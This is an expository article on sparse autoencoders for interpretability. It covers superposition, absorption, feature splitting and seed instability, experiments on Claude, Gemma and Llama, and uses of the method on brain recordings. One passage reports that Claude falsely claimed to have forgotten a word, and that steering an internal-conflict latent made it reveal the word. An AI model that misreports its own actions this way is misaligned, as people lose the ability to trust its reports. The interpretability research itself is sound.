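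If the dictionary is too small, some features won't have their own latents. Suppose two equally common features never occur together, their directions are 60 degrees apart, and only one latent is available. If the latent points along one feature, the squared error is 0 for that feature and 0.75 for the other. If it points halfway between them, the error is 0.25 for each, or 0.5 in total. The best latent therefore responds equally to both features, and an observer might call it polysemantic. Pointing halfway gives a lower error than pointing along one feature whenever the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

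Features that are further apart are more likely to be left out of the dictionary. When three features form a triangle and there are only two latents, the best solution is to match two of the features exactly and leave out the third, since no non-negative sum of those two can describe any of it.

Making the dictionary larger reduces these errors, so we can't use reconstruction alone to decide how large to make it. In the extreme case, a dictionary could contain a direction for every pattern in the training data. Each pattern would then need only one active latent, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but we would learn nothing about what the patterns have in common.

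Dictionaries develop several other problems long before that point. Some latents become dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Researchers commonly count a latent as dead if it activates on fewer than 0.01 per cent of inputs, but a latent for a very rare feature could fall below this cutoff too. In a poorly tuned SAE, dead latents can make up 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary. If a ReLU latent is zero for every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training can't improve it. Researchers often restart dead latents using patterns that the SAE reconstructs badly.

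Other latents may be near copies of one another. O'Neill and colleagues found that SAEs learned many strongly overlapping directions even with exactly as many latents as true features. The overlap decreased when they fixed the length of every direction at 1.

As a dictionary grows, one latent can also split into several more specific ones. This may be an improvement, as when a latent for the word "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks. But the new latents may only distinguish trivial details. The number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features because it depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides them.

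A related problem, called absorption, comes from favoring sparse codes. Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions. A correct code for "short" uses two latents, each with strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions can represent the same activity with a strength of 1.41. This code is sparser and the reconstruction is still perfect, but the latent for words that start with S does not activate for "short", so a detector based on that latent would miss the word.

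### Features that always occur together

Sparse coding can't separate two features that always occur together in the same proportion. Suppose whiskers and fur have separate directions in a network, w₁ and w₂, but every photograph that contains one contains an equal amount of the other. Their contribution to the activity is then always a multiple of w₁ + w₂. The activity doesn't determine w₁ and w₂, because any two directions with the same sum would produce the same patterns. The sparsest dictionary uses a single latent for both, as in absorption.

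If the two features always occur together but their strengths vary separately, the activity shows which plane contains both directions. Sparsity still does little to identify the directions within that plane, because the true code never has one feature without the other. A single latent for their sum may describe most photographs well enough.

Different data might solve this problem, but a larger dictionary or a better encoder can't. Pictures of fur without whiskers would add patterns along w₂ alone, and a program could then learn the two directions separately. This works only if the network uses a separate direction for each feature. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks sometimes merged features that occurred together into a single direction.

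## How well have such dictionaries worked on artificial networks?

In a simulation, researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the features they put into the data. Nobody has a list of the true features in a trained language model, so researchers test its dictionaries indirectly. They check whether people can describe what activates a latent, whether changing the latent changes the output as expected from that description, and how well the network performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activity. SAEs have often done well on these tests since 2023, but later experiments suggest that some of the tests are too easy to pass.

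### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, first tried to train networks that wouldn't need a dictionary. It allowed so few neurons to be active at once that superposition became impossible. The neurons were still polysemantic, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a small example.

Suppose a network has one neuron, which can only be on or off. It receives one of four equally common inputs, A, B, C or D, and must predict the next word, which is different for each input. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can give the right word a probability of 1 after A, but must split its probability evenly among three words after any other input. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and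 B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which responds to both A and B.

Bricken and colleagues trained an ordinary one-layer transformer and looked for its features afterwards. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons. Their network had 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion patterns of activity, and mostly studied an SAE with 4,096. Of its latents, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million.

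One of the researchers then rated how interpretable the neurons and the remaining latents were, without knowing which was which. The examples came from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic when it is most active. The rater scored 412 of these levels, from 162 neurons and latents. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

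A single rater from the team is weak evidence for such a large claim, but an automated test gave a similar result. Claude wrote a description of each neuron or latent, then used it to judge which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the neurons' activity, the network kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and 94.5 per cent when the SAE had 131,072 latents. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages may overstate the method's success, because the missing part could consist of a very large number of rare features.

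### One latent in detail

One of the 4,096 latents responds to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. This script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. The latent does not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different Arabic latent.

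The latent affects the network's output in the way its description predicts. When the researchers set it to zero, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its maximum while the network continued a list of numbers, the text it generated matched the description. This is independent evidence for the description, because the SAE was trained only on the neurons' activity, not on how that activity affects the output.

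No single neuron is equivalent to this latent. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that best matches the latent's activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages are good candidates for superposition because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second network from different random weights and trained a separate dictionary on it. One latent in the second dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic latent. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second dictionary, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron and its best match in the second network.

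The researchers chose the Arabic latent partly because a program can recognise Arabic script. Most latents are harder to check this thoroughly because no simple program can recognise what they respond to, such as passages about fantasy games.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently applied SAEs to the same problem in work that first appeared in 2023. These early studies used small networks. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model:

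| Latents | Dead latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Most latents didn't correspond to any one neuron. In a sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

To see what the latents do, the researchers held some of them at artificial values while Claude responded to a prompt. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

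Another latent responds to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised it, Claude reported an error in code that had none. When they pushed it far below zero, Claude gave the output that the correct code would have produced, even though the code contained a mistake. A third latent responds to functions that add numbers. When the researchers set it to five times its maximum, Claude gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

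These tests show that the latents' directions can influence Claude in specific ways, but not how much Claude normally relies on them, because such extreme values never occur without intervention. In a gentler test, the researchers gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how setting latents to zero changed its preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The two latents with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Some of the most active latents had less effect and responded to little more than the words "be" and "alone".

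Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries were incomplete. The SAEs left up to 35 per cent of the variation in Claude's activity unexplained. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The team thought Claude probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with this method would take more computing power than training Claude. Some features may also be spread across several layers, so an SAE for one layer would capture only part of them.

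Researchers have had no direct way to measure how well these dictionaries work. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a network's activations accurately while using few latents at a time, but nobody knows how to balance accuracy and sparsity so that the latents match the model's features.

### Larger dictionaries split features

The growing number of San Francisco latents in the table is an example of what Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. They studied another case in the one-layer network, where the dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code for writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

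Of the three latents, one responds mainly to letters in base64 and another to digits. This distinction helps the network predict the next token, because the program that divides text into tokens merges two neighbouring digits, so a token for a single digit is never followed by another digit. Splitting also revealed a distinction that the researchers had not thought to look for. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the examples that activated it most strongly and found ordinary text written in base64.

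Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network's true features form clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary would have one latent summarizing each cluster, and a larger dictionary would have a separate latent for each feature in the cluster. If they are right, choosing the wrong size does little harm, and the latents would stop changing once the dictionary was large enough.

No dictionary for Claude has reached that point. The larger ones contained latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. In the one-layer network, some of the finer latents combined parts of several coarser ones, so larger dictionaries don't simply subdivide the latents of smaller ones.

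The largest dictionary is still far from covering rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an even chance of capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live latents. If Claude represents such concepts, the set of latents should keep changing as dictionaries grow well beyond the sizes anyone has tried.

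### Specific latents absorb general ones

Splitting can also damage the general latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right with how many cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate for "short", even though the model could identify the word's first letter.

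A second latent, for the word "short", represented "starts with S" in place of the main latent. The researchers trained a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to labelled examples, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent overlapped with this direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

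Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was still using the "starts with S" feature, although the latent named after that feature was inactive.

Absorption doesn't require superposition. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four invented features whose directions were perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, so they didn't interfere. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present. Feature 0 was present on 25 per cent of inputs and feature 1 on 5 per cent,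 so the latent missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it. Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. If a latent for words that start with L splits into one for capital L and one for small l, both new latents follow a clear rule. With absorption, a latent might respond to words that start with S, except "short" and perhaps a few others, and still look like an ordinary detector to anyone who checks only its strongest examples.

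### Different runs find different latents

Each SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If training recovers the network's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents appeared in both runs. They found the same problem in three language models and with several types of SAE.

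Paulo and Belrose used a stricter comparison than Bricken and colleagues, whose typical correlation of 0.72 between dictionaries for two different networks looks much better. Bricken and colleagues matched each latent with its closest counterpart, even if another latent already had the same match. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one and compared both their encoder weights and decoder directions.

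Too little training data could be one reason for the instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with four types of SAE and three language models. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both similarities (cosines, where 1 means the same direction) were above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, they found:

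| Training tokens | Same partner, Batch TopK | Shared, Batch TopK | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

More data made the latents more reproducible, but at 50 million tokens most still failed the strict test. Reconstruction accuracy was often close to the reference with far less data. Automated interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data and were sometimes higher with less. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a network's activity well and have latents that are easy to describe, even when it has been trained on too little data for those latents to be reproducible.

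Having the same partner is only weak evidence that a latent and its partner respond to the same feature. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the smaller run responded to words about medicine, especially cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The percentages may also overstate how well dictionaries trained from different seeds would match. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely by chance and suggests that both runs started from the same random weights.

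Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data learn the same latents if several conditions hold. One condition is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If whiskers and fur always occur together, for example, many pairs of directions can represent them equally well, and training on more data of the same kind won't single out one pair.

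### Stable subspaces and newer designs

One reply to these results is that the unstable latents may be different descriptions of something stable. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even between different language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that latents that change with the seed tend to cluster in a few dimensions that stay the same across seeds. These latents also contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

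For example, suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each set has three mutually perpendicular directions, and weighted sums of either set can describe every pattern in the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so the two runs have no directions in common by the 0.7 criterion.

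If this reply is right, SAEs can still find real structure in the network, but each latent is not necessarily one of the network's features. Researchers who accept it should name the whole space rather than its individual latents.

Better SAEs might also help, but changes to their design have had mixed results so far. TopK SAEs avoid the shrinkage of ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found that they depend more on the random seed, even at the same sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs divide the latents into nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the activity without the latents outside it. This encourages the smallest group to keep general features intact. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues used, the smallest group contained 1/32 of the latents. In their experiments, more training data alone did not reliably reduce absorption.

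### Dictionaries for random networks

High interpretability scores can also come from the text rather than from what the network has learned. Even a network with random weights turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity. An SAE can find a latent for that pattern, and a simple description such as "responds to the word 'file'" can then score highly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with three random versions of each. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first random version was the model before training. The second had its weights replaced by random numbers of the same typical size. The third was randomized in the same way but kept its trained embeddings, the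 vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

They trained TopK SAEs on all the versions and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then used only that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activate it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of random and trained networks about equally well.

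In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. The automated score gives full credit for such simple latents.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer network. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Their automated scores did differ between the trained and shuffled networks, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap is larger in small models than in large ones.

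Even an SAE that has learned very little can score well. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) with SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

These controls show that a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned or uses. They don't undermine the tests in which researchers changed a latent and observed the output. Changing the Arabic latent made Arabic text more likely, and a random network has no ability to produce Arabic that a latent could affect.

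### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a researcher already knows which feature to look for, a linear probe is usually a better detector than a latent. Chanin and colleagues tested both on identifying the first letter of a word, and no SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents tended to miss many words, while those with many active latents gave more false alarms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries.

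SAEs did better than probes when there were very few labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues built probes from the few prompts they had used to find certain latents, subtracting Claude's activity on the negative examples from its activity on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer Claude as intended, even where the corresponding latent had worked. They caution that probes may do much better with more examples.

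The comparison with probes also leaves out the main attraction of a dictionary, that nobody has to name the features in advance. A probe for base64 would not have revealed that the network treats encoded text differently from other data.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

A dictionary should also improve on the simplest alternative, the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues compared how well the two trace circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network sufficient to produce a particular behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is".

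The researchers estimated how much each unit contributes to this preference, kept the units with the highest estimates as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activity. If the circuit is good, nearly all of the preference remains after this step, and nearly all of it disappears when only the circuit's units are set to their averages.

Previous studies had found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE latents. According to Arora and colleagues, those studies mistakenly treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. This vector is a weighted sum of the real neurons' activations and has no privileged basis. Using the activations themselves made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

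The circuits of latents were still somewhat smaller than the circuits of neurons until the researchers also changed how they scored the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the effect of many small changes to a unit. The new method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the network at their current values, so it can trace every unit's effect in a single pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for an almost perfect circuit, and the neurons were as sparse a basis as the latents. Experiments with two Gemma models supported this conclusion.

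Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including a "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

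These results seriously weaken one argument for dictionaries, that a circuit of neurons would be too large to trace. SAEs also leave a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret, whereas neurons describe the MLP exactly.

But a circuit can be sparse even if its neurons aren't monosemantic. Like the BERT neurons, these neurons may also respond to features missing from such a narrow set of sentences. One neuron in the group that makes the model output "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". Bricken and colleagues used a much broader range of text when they found that their rater couldn't make sense of the typical neuron. The networks also differ, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in newer models may keep neurons sparser.

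The comparison is also incomplete because Arora and colleagues did not test an SAE trained directly on the neurons' activations. The SAEs they used described the MLP's output, the attention output and the residual stream. Even the neuron circuits contained too many units for a person to understand easily, so the researchers want better ways to group them.

Neurons can therefore be good units for finding what causes a particular answer, but much poorer ones for describing in general what a network represents.

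### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of the features the network uses. This is compatible with the steering results, because a latent can have a specific effect on the output even if another run would have divided the same activity differently.

A test with Claude shows how such a latent can be useful. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. One of the latents active just before this answer was for internal conflict. When the researchers held this latent at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They hadn't expected this latent to matter, so they wouldn't have thought to train a probe for it.

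Latents are less reliable for checking that a feature is absent. For example, the latent for words that start with S was inactive for "short" even though the model was using that feature.

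## Can the same method separate features in brain recordings?

A recording from 449 neurons gives 449 firing rates for every picture an animal sees. Researchers could in principle train a sparse autoencoder on these lists of numbers, as they do on a language model's activations. So far, though, they have mostly decomposed recordings into a small number of components. They have applied overcomplete dictionaries mostly to artificial networks that were trained on brain data or used to predict it.

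### Grouping images by the activity they produce

In a 2023 study of artificial and biological networks, Klindt and colleagues looked for directions with a clearer meaning than single neurons. They reused two sets of recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex. One came from Vinken and colleagues, who recorded 449 neurons while monkeys viewed 447 faces and 932 other objects. The other was Higgins and colleagues' set of 159 face cells.

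Klindt and colleagues grouped the images with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with K provisional patterns of activity and assigns each image to the pattern most similar to the activity it evokes. It then replaces each pattern with the average activity for the images in its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each final average is a direction in the activation space.

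A program then took the test in which people guess which of two new images activates a unit more strongly. It did better with the K-means directions than with single neurons in both sets of recordings, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. The improvement was at least as large as in ResNet-50, an artificial network. In the first set, some directions stood for faces, and others for keyboard keys, round objects or written characters.

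Higgins and colleagues found that single face cells follow single properties, such as smiling. The result for the second set seems to contradict this, but both findings can be true because Higgins and colleagues compared the cells with arbitrary weighted sums, while K-means picks out particular ones. When Klindt and colleagues compared the cells and the K-means directions with the units of 400 β-VAEs, the directions tended to match better.

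K-means directions might also look more meaningful than single cells simply because they draw on many cells. Two images that produce the same firing rate in one cell may have little else in common, but two that produce nearly the same rates in 449 cells probably look alike, even if each cell responds to a random property of the image. Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions also scored higher than single units in untrained artificial networks, much as Heap and colleagues later found high interpretability scores for SAEs trained on random language models. A fairer test would compare the improvement in the cortex with that in an untrained network of the same size given the same images.

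K-means also can't separate several features in the same image, as an overcomplete dictionary is meant to, because it puts each image in exactly one group. A picture of a cat and a car has to join the cats, join the cars or form a group with similar pictures. The number of groups also isn't a measure of how many features there are. For a ResNet-50 layer with 256 units, the interpretability scores hardly changed between 128, 256 and 512 groups.

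Klindt and colleagues also added together the activity of every possible pair of neurons. In both the cortex and ResNet-50, most sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable neuron of the pair, but some were easier. Neurons that were hard to interpret on their own improved most. We would expect this from the example of the rotated cats and cars, where adding the two mixed neurons cancels "car" and leaves only "cat". That example has two features on two neurons, so such improvements don't require superposition.

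### Do the same features appear in different brains?

Klindt and colleagues also analysed data from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Eight people had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. K-means directions were easier to interpret than single voxels in every visual area. They also carried over better between people and between sessions.

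A voxel contains many neurons, so a voxel that responds to several unrelated features is only weak evidence that its individual neurons do. If half the neurons in a voxel respond only to cats and the other half only to cars, the voxel responds to both, although no single neuron does. The better match across people and sessions could mean that different brains share features, but it could also arise because each direction combines many voxels, which cancels some of the measurement noise.

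Comparing single neurons avoids this averaging. Zhou and Klindt tested whether easily interpreted neurons have close counterparts in another brain, using recordings from two macaques, Tito (110 neurons) and Chabo (58 neurons), that viewed the same 3,200 images. For each neuron, they computed a Machine Interpretability Score and its highest correlation with any neuron in the other monkey.

| Neurons scored | Matched with | Correlation between the two scores | p-value |
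|---|---|---|---|
| 110 from Tito | 58 from Chabo | 0.158 | 0.099 |
| 58 from Chabo | 110 from Tito | 0.135 | 0.31 |

Both correlations are positive, as predicted, but neither is significant at the 5 per cent level. With so few neurons, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.19 for Tito and 0.26 for Chabo to be significant. The test could therefore have missed a weak relationship, but it provides little evidence of one.

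### Separating stages of a movement

Neurons in the motor cortex are often active both while a monkey prepares to reach for something and while it reaches. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, introduced sparse component analysis (SCA) to separate such stages without telling the program when each one occurs. For a table X of firing rates over time, SCA minimises

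|X − ZV|² + λ₁ Σ|Z| + λ₂|VVᵀ − I|²

Each row of V is a direction across the neurons, and Z gives the strength of each direction at each moment. The first two terms are the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty of sparse coding, although SCA allows negative strengths. The third term, in which I is the identity matrix, is smallest when the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. SCA also weights the reconstruction error so that periods of high firing don't dominate.

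Minimising the sparsity penalty can undo a rotation. If only preparation is active, with strength 1, the correct axes give a penalty of 1. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same activity has two strengths of 0.71, which give a penalty of 1.41. *Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) tested this method in a simplified simulation with two overlapping processes. Rotating the PCA axes to minimise the penalty raised the average correlation with the true processes from about 0.63 to 0.85.

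SCA fails when the processes overlap too much in time. Suppose two processes each last 100 milliseconds and are active together for t milliseconds. The correct axes give a total penalty of 200 for any t. With axes rotated by 45 degrees, the penalty is 1.41 per millisecond whether one process is active or both, so the total is 1.41 × (200 − t), which is lower than 200 when t exceeds about 58. SCA then returns one component for what the processes share and another for how they differ.

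Zimnik and colleagues tested SCA on brain recordings from monkeys that waited for a signal, reached for a target, held their hand there and returned it. In each of the eight components they requested, a single stage (preparing, moving or holding) accounted for more than 60 per cent of the activity across those stages. The components from PCA mixed the stages much more, although both methods reconstructed the recordings about equally well.

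As a further check, the researchers used the known timing of the task to find separate components for each stage, then tried to reconstruct each SCA component from those of a single stage. The reconstructions explained 93 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 79 per cent for PCA components and 72 per cent for randomly rotated ones. When they applied SCA only to the waiting period, where they expected no separate stages, it found none.

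SCA's dictionary is not overcomplete. Even with 24 components, Zimnik and colleagues had fewer components than neurons, and the third term of the formula penalises the overlapping directions that superposition requires. SCA can therefore show that mixed neurons carry separable signals, but it isn't designed to find more signals than neurons. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* applies SCA to larger recordings to look for many components, each active only during particular movements. This search concerns how many dimensions the activity has, a number that can be high without superposition.

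### Separating signals within one neuron

SCA needs a population of neurons, but the timing of a single neuron's spikes can also separate two signals. For example, some dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond both to how noticeable an event is (its salience) and to how rewarding it is (its value).

Suppose each unit of salience adds 4, 1 and 0 spikes in three successive time windows, and each unit of value adds 0, 2 and 2. If a reward adds 4, 7 and 6 spikes, the first window gives a salience of 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the last gives a value of 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Together these account for the 7 spikes in the middle window, since 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The total of 17 spikes would not be enough to separate salience from value.

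*Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues, 2025) presents DUNL, a method that learns neurons' typical responses, or kernels, from recordings. It describes a neuron's activity as a baseline plus a few kernels, each starting at a particular time with a particular strength. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), DUNL separated salience from value in dopamine neurons on single trials, without averaging over repetitions.

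DUNL is a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE), but its encoder repeats a sparse-coding step many times instead of computing the code all at once, which should reduce the errors that come from a one-step encoder. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* used 100 repetitions. It also gave DUNL the times of the odour pulses and had it learn only one kernel for each neuron, so DUNL had much less to learn than an SAE does in a language model.

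Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, needed only tiny dictionaries to describe the light they measured from dopamine axons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while a mouse explored objects in a box. One kernel was enough for the ventral (lower) striatum, and two gave the best description of the dorsal (upper) striatum. The second kernel fits their hypothesis that the dorsal striatum combines value with other information, such as movement or threat. But the optical fibre collects light from many axons at once, so different axons could carry the two signals.

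The signal is measured repeatedly over time, so a one-second kernel in 50-millisecond steps has 20 values. Two kernels for one signal are therefore not overcomplete. Ba also notes that a person usually has to label what DUNL finds, and asks whether the components are the true ones.

The method in NLDisco, a software package for recordings from many neurons, is closer to the SAEs used on language models. *NLDisco*, a tutorial for the package, describes using SAEs to find latents that correspond to an animal's behaviour or surroundings. As with any SAE, the user can choose more latents than neurons. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* reports that the method recovers the known features of an artificial data set. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the method recovers the features of a brain.

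### A dictionary for a model of mouse recordings

POYO+ is a transformer that predicts what a mouse saw or did from recordings of its visual cortex. It was trained on hundreds of calcium-imaging sessions with 256 mice. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) inserted a TopK SAE just before the output of POYO+, where the model summarises the recording in 64 numbers. The SAE had 192 latents, more than the 64 numbers it encoded, so its dictionary was overcomplete. The best version kept 20 latents active at a time and explained 88.5 per cent of the variation in the 64 numbers.

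The researchers examined how POYO+ processed brain recordings from mice watching striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions, at one of five temporal frequencies. The original model identified direction and frequency each about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing direction and 20 per cent for guessing frequency. With the SAE in place, both accuracies stayed above 40 per cent.

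The latents were more selective than the original 64 numbers, but still far from responding to just one pattern each. The median latent responded to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency (40 per cent), compared with 90 per cent for the original numbers. The comparison favours the SAE, because there is little reason to expect numbers that feed into a linear readout to be selective.

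The strongest evidence comes from switching latents off. When Freeman and colleagues set the latents for the 0-degree direction to zero, POYO+ became much worse at recognising that direction but recognised the others almost as well as before. They did the same with latents for a cell type. Each mouse in the data was genetically modified so that only certain cells glowed, and their type could be identified from the activity inside POYO+, although it had not been trained to do this. Switching off the latents for SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, lowered the accuracy of identifying those cells from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not significantly change the accuracy for VIP cells, another inhibitory type.

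Accuracy for SST cells didn't fall further partly because some of the remaining latents carried information about both cell types. Some decrease was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the SST latents with the same kind of statistical model they used to measure accuracy. The lack of a clear effect on VIP cells is therefore more informative than the decrease for SST cells.

These latents describe POYO+, and some of what POYO+ represents is unrelated to what the mouse's brain represents. For example, POYO+ represents which cells an experimenter has made to glow, information that the visual cortex does not use. A latent can therefore be selective, and affect the model's predictions in the expected way, without corresponding to a feature in the brain.

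### Why mixed neurons make similar systems look different

Researchers often compare an artificial network with a brain by checking how well the units of one match or predict those of the other. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that this comparison can underestimate how much the two have in common.

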